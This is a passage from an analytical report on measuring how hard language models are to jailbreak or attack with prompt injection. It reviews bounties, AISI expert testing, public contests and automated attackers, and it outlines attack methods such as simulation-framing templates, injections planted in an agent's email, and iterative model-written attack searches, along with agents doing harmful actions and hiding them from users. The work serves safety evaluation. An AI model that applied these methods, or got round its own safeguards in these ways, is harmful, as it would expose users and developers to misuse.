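| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
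| The same idea, with a first check on the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Anthropic describes the last system as ready for production. It flagged 0.05 per cent of queries in a month of real traffic, and red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. Anthropic says the system has the lowest successful attack rate of any approach it has tested.

That is true of the measured rates, but the evidence that it is harder to break is modest. If it were as easy to break per query as the system in the first row, a split at least this favourable would still happen about 15 per cent of the time. We can learn almost nothing from comparing it with the two middle rows. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions, gave red teamers the old ones to practise on, and shifted the rewards towards universal attacks. These changes should have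 made the test harder on the safeguards, which counts in the new systems' favour.

The zero in the third row applies only to the bounty. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty can therefore miss a universal jailbreak that other people can find.

They also report how long successful attackers said they had worked. The four universal jailbreaks in the first row took 27 hours on average, and the one in the second row took 100. For the production system, the single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours. Like the averages over successes in the last section, these figures leave out everyone who failed. Attackers spent 1,736 hours in total on the production system, 58 times the finder's own 30 hours. Those 30 hours are also the longest "minimum discovery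 time" of the four systems, but this is weak evidence that the production system is the hardest to jailbreak, because the shortest of 13 times will usually be shorter than a single time even if the systems are equally hard. Cunningham and colleagues accept that such measures depend heavily on how much testing a system received, so they use the rate per query as their main measure.

### How Anthropic estimated the hours

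The people attacking Claude did not record their hours, so Anthropic estimated them from its usage logs. It divided time into fixed-length intervals and counted a person as working throughout any interval in which they sent at least one query.

The estimated time depends a lot on the choice of interval. Suppose someone sends messages at 10:02, 10:04 and 10:50. Counting the five-minute intervals that contain a message gives ten minutes of work, while counting one-hour intervals gives an hour. The hour is closer to the truth if the person spent the gap planning the next attack, and ten minutes is closer if they took a break.

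For the first bounty, Sharma and colleagues chose the length that best matched the hours reported by 69 participants in a survey. They paid 50 dollars for a response, whatever the answer. The chosen length gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's summaries corresponds to the low end of this interval. Sharma and colleagues warn that the estimate could be too high because people may overstate their hours. Programs that send queries while nobody is working could also inflate it, but leaving out queries that came too fast for a person to type changed the total by less than 150 hours.

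Cunningham and colleagues used five-minute intervals for the 1,736 hours. Unless the survey led to the same interval length, an hour in one study isn't the same amount of work as an hour in the other. Red teamers on the production system also made about 114 attempts per recorded hour, or one every 32 seconds, which leaves little time to read a reply and think. Probably some of them used programs to send their attempts, or the logs missed a lot of thinking time.

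### What no successes, or one, can prove

We assume for now that the hazard is a constant λ universal jailbreaks per hour of work. By the rule in the last section, if T hours pass without a success, we can be 95 per cent confident that λ is at most 3/T. The first bounty had 3,000 hours without a success, so the upper bound is about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

With one success there is a limit on each side. The lowest plausible rate is the one at which there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of finding any, which makes λT equal to 0.0253. The highest is the one at which there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of finding as few as one:

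e^(−λT) × (1 + λT) = 0.025

This gives λT = 5.57. For one success in 3,700 hours, the rate could be between one per 660 hours and one per 146,000 hours.

| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Average hours needed to find one (95 per cent confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First bounty, cautious estimate | 3,000 | 0 | More than 1,000 |
| First bounty, central estimate | 4,720 | 0 | More than 1,580 |
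| Demonstration, people who passed a question | 3,700 | 1 | 660 to 146,000 |
| Demonstration, everyone | 10,000 | 1 | 1,800 to 395,000 |
| Production system | 1,736 | 0 | More than 580 |

The production system has the weakest guarantee of the three only because people spent the fewest hours attacking it. To show with the same confidence that a universal jailbreak takes more than 10,000 hours on average, a company would need 30,000 hours of attacks without a success, about eight times as many hours as the 339 people in the demonstration spent.

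A limit of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours also leaves some risk. At that rate, one person working for 100 hours has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one. A popular model could easily attract 1,000 people working ten hours each, and together they would find about ten.

The first bounty and the demonstration were too different to combine into one success in 6,700 hours. The bounty used ten questions on several kinds of weapon and a system that refused nearly half of all ordinary traffic, while the demonstration used eight questions on chemical weapons alone. If both systems had the same hazard, a single success would fall in the demonstration 55 per cent of the time, so the result is consistent with equal hazards. But one success is too little data to reveal a difference between the systems, so this is no reason to treat them as the same.

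The assumption of a constant hazard is doubtful. All four people who passed the demonstration did so in its last two days. If successes were equally likely on each of the seven days, this would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. People learned from the grader as they went, and Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, which probably brought in more effort. If the hazard rises, we can learn little about one long effort from many short ones. The 183 people in the first bounty worked about 26 hours each on average, by the central estimate, so their results can't establish what any of them would have done in 200 hours.

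### AISI's expert hours

AISI uses a small number of specialists who attack systems with the developer's cooperation. In its best-known result, a red teamer needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one leading system, and more than 7 hours on another released six months later.

The expert took 10 minutes on the earlier system to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The later system took 7 hours and needed a new method. The first time therefore mostly measures whether the developer had kept up with published attacks, while the second measures how long an expert takes to invent a new one.

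Each time comes from a single successful search. If the chance of success per hour were constant and the same for both systems, the later search would take at least 40 times as long as the earlier one about 2.4 per cent of the time, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. But AISI chose this pair as an example from a larger body of tests, which makes a striking gap more likely. The 7-hour result alone is consistent with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. If ten experts each worked separately until they succeeded, the range would narrow to about 0.6 to 2.1 times their measured average. This would be practical at AISI's speeds and would make the published times much more useful.

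AISI found that the time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the subject and the developer. Experts needed far longer to jailbreak the same model for biological misuse than for other forbidden requests. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems from other developers, while other systems took specialists many hours. AISI attributes this mostly to how much effort a company has put into its defences and where it has deployed them. A subject with few harmless uses is also easier to defend, since a strict classifier blocks fewer legitimate users. AISI also found that some models answered certain forbidden requests without a jailbreak, even in a well-defended subject.

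Computer security is a hard subject to safeguard because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. In OpenAI's tests, the monitors for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8 per cent of difficult biology cases and 80.6 per cent of difficult cybersecurity cases. The test sets differ, but the gap fits AISI's experience. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, AISI's team got hacking tips out of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, in about six hours.

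In several rounds of testing GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix them. OpenAI says AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some of them worked on long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, with little apparent loss of ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before release, but AISI expects more testing to find similar ones. "Within hours" is too vague to show whether GPT-5.6 is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.5.

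Unlike ordinary attackers, AISI's team could see the reasoning of the model that checks for violations, the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. This access must have shortened the search, though nobody has published how long the same people would take without it.

An expert hour can also include a lot of automated work. The Indian Express describes four AISI experts whose requests a chatbot refused until they used their own program to send it thousands of automated prompts. A specialist with such a program may need fewer hours than an equally skilled person typing prompts by hand. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts. It also warns that its tests measure whether a model complies with a request, not whether the answer is correct or a novice could use it.

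AISI's hours and Anthropic's aren't directly comparable, because AISI reports the time a successful expert needed with inside information, while Anthropic's totals include the time of everyone who failed. The closest comparison is between AISI's 7 hours and the 27 and 100 hours that Anthropic's successful bounty hunters reported, which are about 4 and 14 times as long. Anthropic's total of 1,736 hours is about 250 times as long.

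As models become more capable, an attacker gains more from the same number of hours spent finding a jailbreak. In December 2026, The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had completed AISI's most difficult simulated cyberattack in just over five hours without human help. AISI ran the test with the usual safeguards off and no human defenders in the network, so the result doesn't measure how hard the model is to jailbreak. But a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity would now give an attacker much more than it would have a year earlier, and six hours of an expert's time would be little compared with that gain.

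### Bounty prizes as a price signal

Schechter's proposal to measure security by the price of a working attack fits universal jailbreaks well, since companies now offer money for them. Anthropic's top prize was $15,000 in its first bounty, $20,000 in its public demonstration, and between $25,000 and $35,000 in its later programmes. OpenAI raised the top prize in its biology bounty from $25,000 to $50,000 in 2026.

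The prize claimed in the demonstration puts an upper limit of $20,000 on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, but only for the version tested, under the demonstration's rules, and with a grader to help.

An unclaimed prize is much harder to interpret. Suppose that a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours on average and a skilled attacker can earn 100 dollars an hour elsewhere. A prize of 35,000 dollars then pays only 35 dollars an hour, so the attacker would be better off doing something else, and the prize would go unclaimed even though the jailbreak could be found. Anthropic's first bounty paid out 95,000 dollars, or about 20 dollars per estimated hour of effort. Rates like this attract people who enjoy the challenge or want the recognition. Someone who plans to use a jailbreak for harm has other reasons to look for one and no reason to report it.

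Paying only the first person to succeed weakens the signal further. An attacker who expects to compete with 50 equally good rivals has a 1 in 51 chance of the prize, and may sensibly stop long before spending 20,000 dollars' worth of time. Once someone wins, nobody else has a reason to continue, so the programme can't show how much longer a second universal jailbreak would have taken. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by paying all four people who passed its demonstration, 55,000 dollars in total, but it decided to do so afterwards, so the prospect of that money couldn't have affected how hard they tried.

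If a company keeps the results of its bounty confidential, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has won the prize. OpenAI doubled its prize, which shows how much the company is willing to pay but not whether anyone had won the smaller one. It could have raised the prize because nobody had won, because too few skilled people had applied, or because somebody had won and the company wanted to find the next flaw before others did. The first explanation would suggest a stronger model and the last a weaker one.

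Some of this uncertainty would go away if companies published the number of active attackers, their estimated hours, the best partial results and the date of any claim. Anthropic published most of these for its first bounty, which made it possible to calculate that the 3,000 hours attackers spent rule out only rates above one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

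## Reading results from competitions and games

Public competitions and games produce thousands of successful attacks, while bounties for universal jailbreaks have produced only a handful, because competition and game organisers set easier goals, offer many models to attack and count every success. The logs of these events are some of the largest records of people attacking language models, but the success rates depend heavily on how the organisers ran the event.

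In most events, the organisers set up a simulated situation, such as a shopping assistant that must not sell a gun to a 14-year-old. Entrants register on a website, pick a goal and a model, write an attack and read the reply. A judge decides whether the attack worked, and a leaderboard ranks the entrants for prizes. The organisers end up with a log of each attack, the reply and the judge's decision. They usually don't know how long entrants spent thinking, what they had already tried on other models, or how many other people looked at the task and left.

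### The early games

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which more than 2,800 people sent over 600,000 prompts to three models. In each of ten challenges, the model had an ordinary task, such as translation, and entrants had to make it output a fixed phrase or a hidden key instead. They solved nine challenges within days, but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis and may have no solution.

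People entered 41,596 prompts for a score, of which 83.2 per cent succeeded, and tried 560,161 prompts in a practice area, of which 7.7 per cent succeeded. People mostly submit attacks they already know will work, so the higher figure is a poor measure of how hard the models were to attack. The lower figure is closer to a rate per attempt, but it probably includes many retests of working attacks. The practice log is also anonymous, so nobody can work out how many attempts each person needed.

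*Tensor Trust* (2023) introduced an online game where players write instructions telling a model to guard a virtual bank account, then try to break into other players' accounts. Many of the attacks also worked on models the game didn't use. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed the game's full log of 563,349 attacks, which runs to February 2024, in *What Victims Take Away*. Players aimed 415,644 of the attacks at each other, and 7.9 per cent of those succeeded.

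The game counted an attack as a success only if the model's entire reply was "access granted". In the main sample, 13,839 attacks met this standard, and another 9,621 got a reply that began with those words but continued. A person who read some of these longer replies, without knowing how the game had scored them, thought that 69 per cent of the ones they read granted access. Counting the same share of all the longer replies as successes would raise the total by almost half.

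The attempts also weren't independent, because the game showed players the full text of every attack on their account. Within a week, players reused 10.0 per cent of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03 per cent of similar attacks they hadn't received. Chen and colleagues found that 23.2 per cent of successful hijacks, in which the model grants access directly, used a text the attacker had first received from someone else. The targets changed too. After players who had lost money revised their defences, the success rate of attacks of the same type against them fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other players. The 7.9 per cent is therefore an average over a contest in which both sides kept learning, and we can't use it to work out how long a lone attacker would have needed.

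In Gandalf, a game by the security firm Lakera, players try to make a model reveal a password, and each level has a different defence. More than a million people have played it since May 2023. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled version run in late 2024, in which 15,448 people sent 279,675 prompts. The game randomly assigned each player one of three models and one of three kinds of application, and shuffled the order of the middle levels. The paper reports the share of sessions in which the attacker failed, where a session is one person's attempts at one level.

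Random assignment stops players from flocking to easy targets, but the groups can still differ on later levels, since only people who pass one level see the next. Players solved more levels on average when the model was a general chatbot than when it only summarised text or discussed a fixed topic. Yet only 2.9 per cent of those who reached the last level of the general chatbot beat it, compared with 6.3 per cent for the summariser and 6.4 per cent for the fixed topic, probably because the easier early levels let more weak players through. Looking only at the last level would therefore make the general chatbot seem the most secure.

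Organisers can also change the defences partway through. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest against an email assistant whose organisers used attacks from the first phase to strengthen the defences for the second. A success rate pooled over both phases would not show how well either set of defences worked.

### The 2025 agent challenge

In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), researchers from Gray Swan and AISI describe a much larger contest, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules. The organisers released 44 scenarios in four weekly waves. Entrants could type attacks directly to the agent or plant them in material it would read. An automated judge gave quick verdicts, which entrants could appeal to human experts at AISI.

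Entrants broke every model on every goal, so the share of goals broken couldn't distinguish one model from another. The success rate could, but it depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per user session. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4 per cent. The published average is 12.7 per cent, at least partly because it is calculated per session, and a session can contain many attempts. Planted attacks succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions and direct ones in 5.7 per cent.

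OpenAI's o3 joined the contest late, when entrants already had weeks of practice and a stock of attacks that worked on other models. The researchers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3. A model's place in the ranking can therefore depend on when it entered.

Some attacks needed almost no adjustment from one goal to the next. With a single template in which only the harmful request changed, entrants could achieve 58 per cent of goals on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B. Both rates are below the 75 per cent that Timm and colleagues require of a universal jailbreak. Gray Swan later built the ART benchmark from the contest's attacks, and Anthropic used it for Claude Opus 4.5.

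### How the denominator changes the result

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up contest in late 2025 that covered only prompt injection. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. The published results cover 37 goals. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and hid this from the user in its final reply.

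Entrants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for a verdict. After the organisers removed exact duplicates, the log held 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate was 3.2 per cent per attempt or 12.8 per cent per submission. Dziemian and colleagues calculate the rate per attempt, which is better for measuring effort because it includes the failed attacks that entrants chose not to submit.

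Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5 per cent of about 12,000 attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5 per cent of about 19,600. The table compares the two models in three ways. The 2 per cent for Opus 4.5 in the first row is its 0.5 per cent attack success rate divided by 23.7 per cent, the share of its harmful actions that also passed the check on the final reply.

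| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts in which the agent took the harmful action | about 16% | about 2% | about 8 |
| Attempts in which it also hid the action | 8.5% | 0.5% | 17 |
| Goals broken at least once | 37 of 37 | 13 of 37 | 2.8 |

For someone who sends one malicious email to each of a thousand strangers' agents, the relevant measure is the success rate per attempt, which is 17 times as high against Gemini as against Opus 4.5. For someone who wants one particular result and can keep trying, the relevant measure is the share of goals achieved. Opus 4.5 failed on more than a third of the goals, although only 0.5 per cent of attempts against it succeeded. The first row applies to an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed, who would succeed against Opus 4.5 about four times as often as the headline rate suggests.

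If the roughly 60 successes against Opus 4.5 had been spread at random across the 37 goals, they would have broken about 30 of them. They broke only 13, so some goals must have been much easier than others or attracted more attempts. The 13 is the total for the whole crowd, which made about 320 attempts per goal against Opus 4.5 and 530 against Gemini. More goals might have been broken if Opus 4.5 had received as many attempts as Gemini.

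The organisers switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could and asked companies to disable their filters, so the contest did not test finished products. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, 2026), Gray Swan repeated the contest several times up to August 2026 and has added a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against production agents. The bounty should give a better idea of what an attacker would face.

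### Why successes kept pace with attempts

Dziemian and colleagues plotted the running total of successes against the running total of attempts for each model. The lines were nearly straight, so attackers succeeded about as often at the end as at the beginning. This seems to conflict with the ASR@k curves described earlier, which flatten as the easy goals run out.

ASR@k counts a goal once, however many times people break it, while the running total counts every success. The organisers removed only identical texts, so a person who had broken an easy goal could break it again with a reworded attack. Entrants could keep collecting successes on the same few goals while the hard ones remained unbroken, so a straight line in the running total doesn't show that the hazard for an unbroken goal stays constant.

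Other influences may also have cancelled out. Entrants learned from each reply, which should raise the rate, while a second wave brought new goals that they had to learn from scratch. The rate did rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective method and reused it. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, the rise coincided with the discovery of templates that worked on many goals.

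The straight lines are still good evidence that entrants weren't running out of ways to attack even the strongest models. To estimate the time to the first jailbreak, someone would have to use the log to plot how many attempts each person made at each goal before the first success. Outsiders can't do this, because Gray Swan has shared the full data only with AISI and its US counterpart and has published just 95 of the attacks. *LLMail-Inject* released all of its attacks.

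### A few people do most of the work

The 50 most active people, about one entrant in nine, accounted for roughly 88 per cent of the attempts, the submissions and the successes. They averaged about 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, while the other 414 people averaged about 80 attempts and between two and three successes. If the same 50 people lead all three lists, their success rate per attempt was no better than the others', and they succeeded more often because they made more attempts. They may also have chosen harder targets, in which case their success rate would understate their skill.

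Skill shows more clearly in the methods that worked on many goals. Dziemian and colleagues grouped nearly identical successful attacks and found five groups that each covered at least three scenarios. The largest group contains 63 attacks that present the whole situation to the agent as a simulation. They worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and one person wrote all of them. Each of the next three groups also came from a single entrant.

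If the person who wrote the simulation template had not entered, the models might have looked somewhat harder to attack, although others could have found something similar. The results of a contest with hundreds of entrants can therefore depend on as few skilled people as those of a small red team. This makes the number of entrants a poor guide to how thoroughly a contest tested a model. Organisers could publish how the results change when they leave out the best few people.

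### Why attacks carry over from strong models to weak ones

Gray Swan chose 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each model and goal, and ran them against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5, and 1 per cent worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The earlier agent challenge had shown the same pattern, and also that models from the same developer tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

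Part of this asymmetry arises simply because more attacks work on weak models. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 attacks work on a weak model and 10 work on a strong one, and that whether an attack works on one model is unrelated to whether it works on the other. About five attacks will work on both, which is half of those that broke the strong model but only 1 per cent of those that broke the weak one. Attacks would seem to transfer mainly from the strong model to the weak one, even though those that broke the strong model were no more likely than any others to break the weak one.

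The success rate of attacks carried over from another model is best compared with how often attacks in general work on the same target. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the contest, and 16 per cent of the whole collection of attacks worked on it, compared with at least 44 per cent of those that had worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions to overcome strong safety training, and that most models share this weakness. Simpler tricks are enough for a weak model, but stronger models have learned to resist them.

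The 44 attacks may also carry over well because of their goals. They cover only the 13 goals on which Opus 4.5 failed, and if those goals are easy on every model, attacks on them will work on other models whatever their quality. Comparing attacks from different models on the same 13 goals would separate the two explanations. Entrants also reused methods that had worked on other models, which makes attacks look more transferable than they would if people had worked on each model separately.

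Whatever the cause, this pattern affects estimates of effort, because someone who breaks the strongest model can reuse the attack on others with almost no extra effort, but practising on a weak model helps little against stronger ones. It also makes tests that replay old attacks even less reliable. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks in the collection came from Opus 4.5, compared with 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a strong model should resist most of them.

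An attack that works once doesn't always work again. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, the success rate was at least 50 per cent but well below 100 per cent. Some of the contest's failed attempts would presumably have succeeded on another try.

### A capture-the-flag event

In a capture-the-flag event, players solve security puzzles and submit hidden codes as proof. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day event from September 2025 with 11 tasks, in which players had to get protected data out of AI systems or trick them into a wrong decision. About 98 per cent of the 217 active players solved the first task and 34 per cent solved the last. Bozdemir and colleagues conclude that simple safeguards are trivial to bypass but layered ones still frustrate skilled people.

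The 98 per cent is inflated because it covers only active players, defined as people who solved at least one task. A person who spent a week on the first task and failed is left out. Of the 504 people who registered, 42 per cent solved the first task and 15 per cent solved the last. Some registrants surely never tried, so the true success rate among people who attempted the first task lies between 42 and 98 per cent.

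According to the log, 170 of the active players opened the last task, so they are a better denominator for its success rate. Of these, 74 (44 per cent) solved it. Among the 124 who had at least ten solved tasks, 73 succeeded, compared with 1 of the other 46. Solving the last task counts towards the ten, which exaggerates the gap but explains only part of it.

The median time to first success in the event was about 19 minutes from when a player first opened a task, and 13.6 hours from the start of the event. The 19-minute figure is closer to working time, since the 13.6-hour figure mostly depends on when people found time to play. Both leave out everyone who never succeeded, the same error as averaging only over successes in the last two sections. If we treated all 504 registrants as attackers, there would be no median to report, because more than half never solved anything.

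### Self-selection and the choice of target

The two agent contests each offered about 86 dollars in prizes per entrant, or less than five dollars per success. Like the bounties, the contests probably attract mostly people who enjoy the challenge. Their results probably overstate what a casual attacker can do, because an ordinary malicious user would have less practice than the leading entrants. They probably also understate what a determined attacker can do, because someone who could steal real money through an agent would be more persistent.

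When people can choose which model to attack, they may give up on a resistant one and move to an easier one. The resistant model then gets less testing and may keep more goals unbroken for that reason alone. In the prompt-injection contest, each entrant saw the models under random made-up names, which kept people from singling out a famous one. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. Although the models attracted similar numbers of people, those people may not have tried equally hard on each one.

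Gandalf's random assignment is a better remedy. A contest could ask every entrant to make a set number of attempts on randomly chosen models and goals before letting them play freely. The assigned attempts would give a fair comparison between models, and the free play would show what people find when they can follow up a promising idea.

### Prizes, spam and feedback

HackAPrompt shows how strongly prizes can steer people's choice of which model to attack. A successful prompt scored its challenge's difficulty rating × (100,000 − the prompt's length in tokens), and the score doubled if the target was ChatGPT. A 500-token prompt lost only 0.5 per cent for its length, so switching to ChatGPT raised the score far more than shortening the prompt. The competition also offered a separate $2,000 prize for attacks on a model called Flan. GPT-3 was the default target and the organisers had expected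 it to be the most popular, but it received only 10 per cent of the practice prompts, while ChatGPT received 49 per cent and Flan 41 per cent.

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest for human attackers that paid 200 dollars for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and anyone could take the prize by writing a shorter one. This rule encourages people to keep attacking goals they have already broken. Attempts after a person's first success on a goal are efforts to shorten the attack, so anyone measuring the time to the first jailbreak should discard them.

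The earlier agent challenge rewarded the total number of successes, as well as speed and being the first to break a target. Rewarding quantity encourages people to send many versions of the same attack. This can greatly change the success rate measured for a strong model, because so few attacks on it succeed. About 60 of 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. One entrant could have lowered that rate from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent by adding 3,000 useless variations, or doubled it to 1 per cent by adding 60 working rewordings of a single attack. Neither would have changed the number of goals broken, which is a good reason to publish that number alongside the success rate.

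Appeals can also push success rates up. Entrants have a reason to appeal when the automated judge wrongly rejects an attack, but no reason to report it when the judge wrongly accepts one. Human reviewers who see only appeals will therefore correct only the mistakes that lower the success rate. The organisers could avoid this by also having people check a random sample of the successes.

Besides the judge's verdicts, entrants get information that a real attacker might not have. Gandalf's level descriptions hint at the defence. In the prompt-injection contest, entrants could read the agent's conversation, knew the exact action they had to trigger and saw the agent's reply. A criminal who plants an instruction in an email may never learn what the agent did with it. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted attack,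 but a more skilled attacker with the same information could exceed them. Real attackers can also follow up over several messages, which the contest didn't allow.

### What the organisers tell the testers

Organisers' instructions also influence results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and the rest automated. Some instructions were only to make the model behave badly, while others named one risk and listed detailed criteria. Only some included examples of attacks.

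To test whether this matters, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to an automated attacker, which used each version to write 100 attacks and tried them on five open-weight models. An AI judge scored the replies. The table gives the share of the 20,812 valid attacks that succeeded.

| Instructions | Success rate |
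| --- | --- |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Naming a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Naming a narrower kind | 16.1% |
| Naming one specific harm | 17.3% |

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. Each of the five original sets either had them or didn't, so any other difference between the sets could explain the gap. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the level of detail, and it made only a small difference. The attackers were also language models, which are sensitive to wording in ways that people may not be. For example, definitions might lower the success rate by making the models refuse to write attacks, and a human tester wouldn't refuse for that reason.

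For people, the study is mainly a reason to repeat the experiment with human testers, which a contest could easily do by randomly assigning entrants different instructions. If examples affect people roughly as much, one contest could report 50% more successes than another against the same model. That would be enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models tested in different contests, but not to close a 17-fold gap like the one between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5.

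## Using an automated attacker in place of people

Feffer and colleagues studied instructions written for human red teamers by giving the instructions to a language model. Most published success rates also come from programs, because people are slow and expensive. Such a rate predicts how often human attackers will succeed only if the program achieves about as many goals as they would. To help someone choose the more resistant of two models, the program only has to rank them as people would. Programs have sometimes matched people's rankings, but their success rates have ranged from a small fraction of people's to well above people's.

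### How automated attackers work and what they cost

According to Nasr and colleagues, most automated attackers that adapt to their target repeatedly propose attempts, score them, keep the best and use those to propose better ones. These attackers differ mainly in how they come up with attempts.

A gradient search uses the target model's weights to calculate which small changes to a text would make a forbidden reply more likely. Outsiders can't run it on commercial systems whose weights are private. The best-known version, from 2023, runs 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to find a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable because a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably.

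In a model-written search, a language model writes the attempts in ordinary text, as in Chao and colleagues' PAIR. Nasr and colleagues' version keeps a pool of past attempts. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads some of them, along with the target's replies and another model's scores from 1 to 10, and writes eight new attempts. At one query per attempt, 800 queries allow 100 rounds.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the model makes five attempts in a row at a goal, with feedback after each, and does this in 32 separate sessions. Training then adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Against one defence, the model made no progress at first, then found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly refined them. Against another, it raised its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about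 the defence, so people still had to check the successes.

The cost of a human attacker is mostly paid time, which rises with every goal, while an automated attack costs a lot to build but little to repeat. Suppose a program takes 16 hours to set up at 100 dollars an hour, then makes 500 attempts per goal at 10 cents each. If a person paid the same rate needs two hours per goal, the program is cheaper overall from the 11th goal. A criminal who wants one result may be better off writing prompts by hand, while a developer with hundreds of goals to test will nearly always automate.

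Automated attackers and people also face different limits. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) describes a method that accepts a lower success rate per attempt and compensates by generating many attempts in parallel. The paper adds that trying them all on a commercial model is often infeasible, partly because companies limit how many requests a customer can send. A person typing by hand rarely reaches those limits but runs out of time and ideas. Comparisons therefore favour people when both get the same number of queries, and programs when both get the same number of hours.

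### A crowd against a single run

Nasr and colleagues' contest for human attackers and their automated search, in which a model wrote the attacks, shared 29 scenarios, so we can compare the two directly. In the contest, more than 500 people competed for 20,000 dollars in prizes over 40 challenges set in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles things like email and travel for a user. Entrants wrote a text that the agent would come across during the user's task, and they succeeded if it made the agent carry out a second, harmful task. This is prompt injection, so the results may not hold for jailbreaks.

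Entrants knew both tasks, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and saw the verdict at the end. The models had false names, and nobody told entrants that some models had defences. To score points, an entrant also had to leave the agent able to finish the user's task. Nasr and colleagues dropped this condition in their main results because the automated search didn't have to meet it.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
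| --- | --- |
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best person who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, one run of up to 800 queries | 69% |
| The other two people who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, and the crowd needed only one of them to succeed. The program ran once per scenario and couldn't start over if it followed a bad idea. The crowd's perfect score therefore doesn't mean that an individual person is better than the program.

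The query counts also differ. Nasr and colleagues found the crowd more efficient overall, with the best participant needing as few as 50 queries. But 300 people sending 50 queries each would send 15,000 in total, almost 19 times the automated search's limit.

Nasr and colleagues think that the search would gain a lot from several independent runs, because its results vary widely from run to run. If each run had a 69 per cent chance of breaking each scenario, three runs would break about 97 per cent of them on average. But if the search could never break the nine or so scenarios it failed on, more runs would add nothing. We can't tell from a single run which is the case, so a fair comparison between the crowd and the program would need many runs of the program.

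The comparison with individuals is fairer. The best person beat the search by about two scenarios, and the search beat the other two people who tried all 29. People who try every scenario are probably more committed than most entrants, so one run of this search did about as well as a dedicated contestant. However, three people are a tiny sample, and they didn't put equal effort into every scenario. Nasr and colleagues say a reliable comparison would have everyone make the same number of attempts at each one.

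The choice of program matters at least as much as the choice between a program and a person. The benchmark's fixed attack text never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search succeeded on 75 per cent of the same tasks. A developer who had tested the model only with the fixed text would have thought it completely robust.

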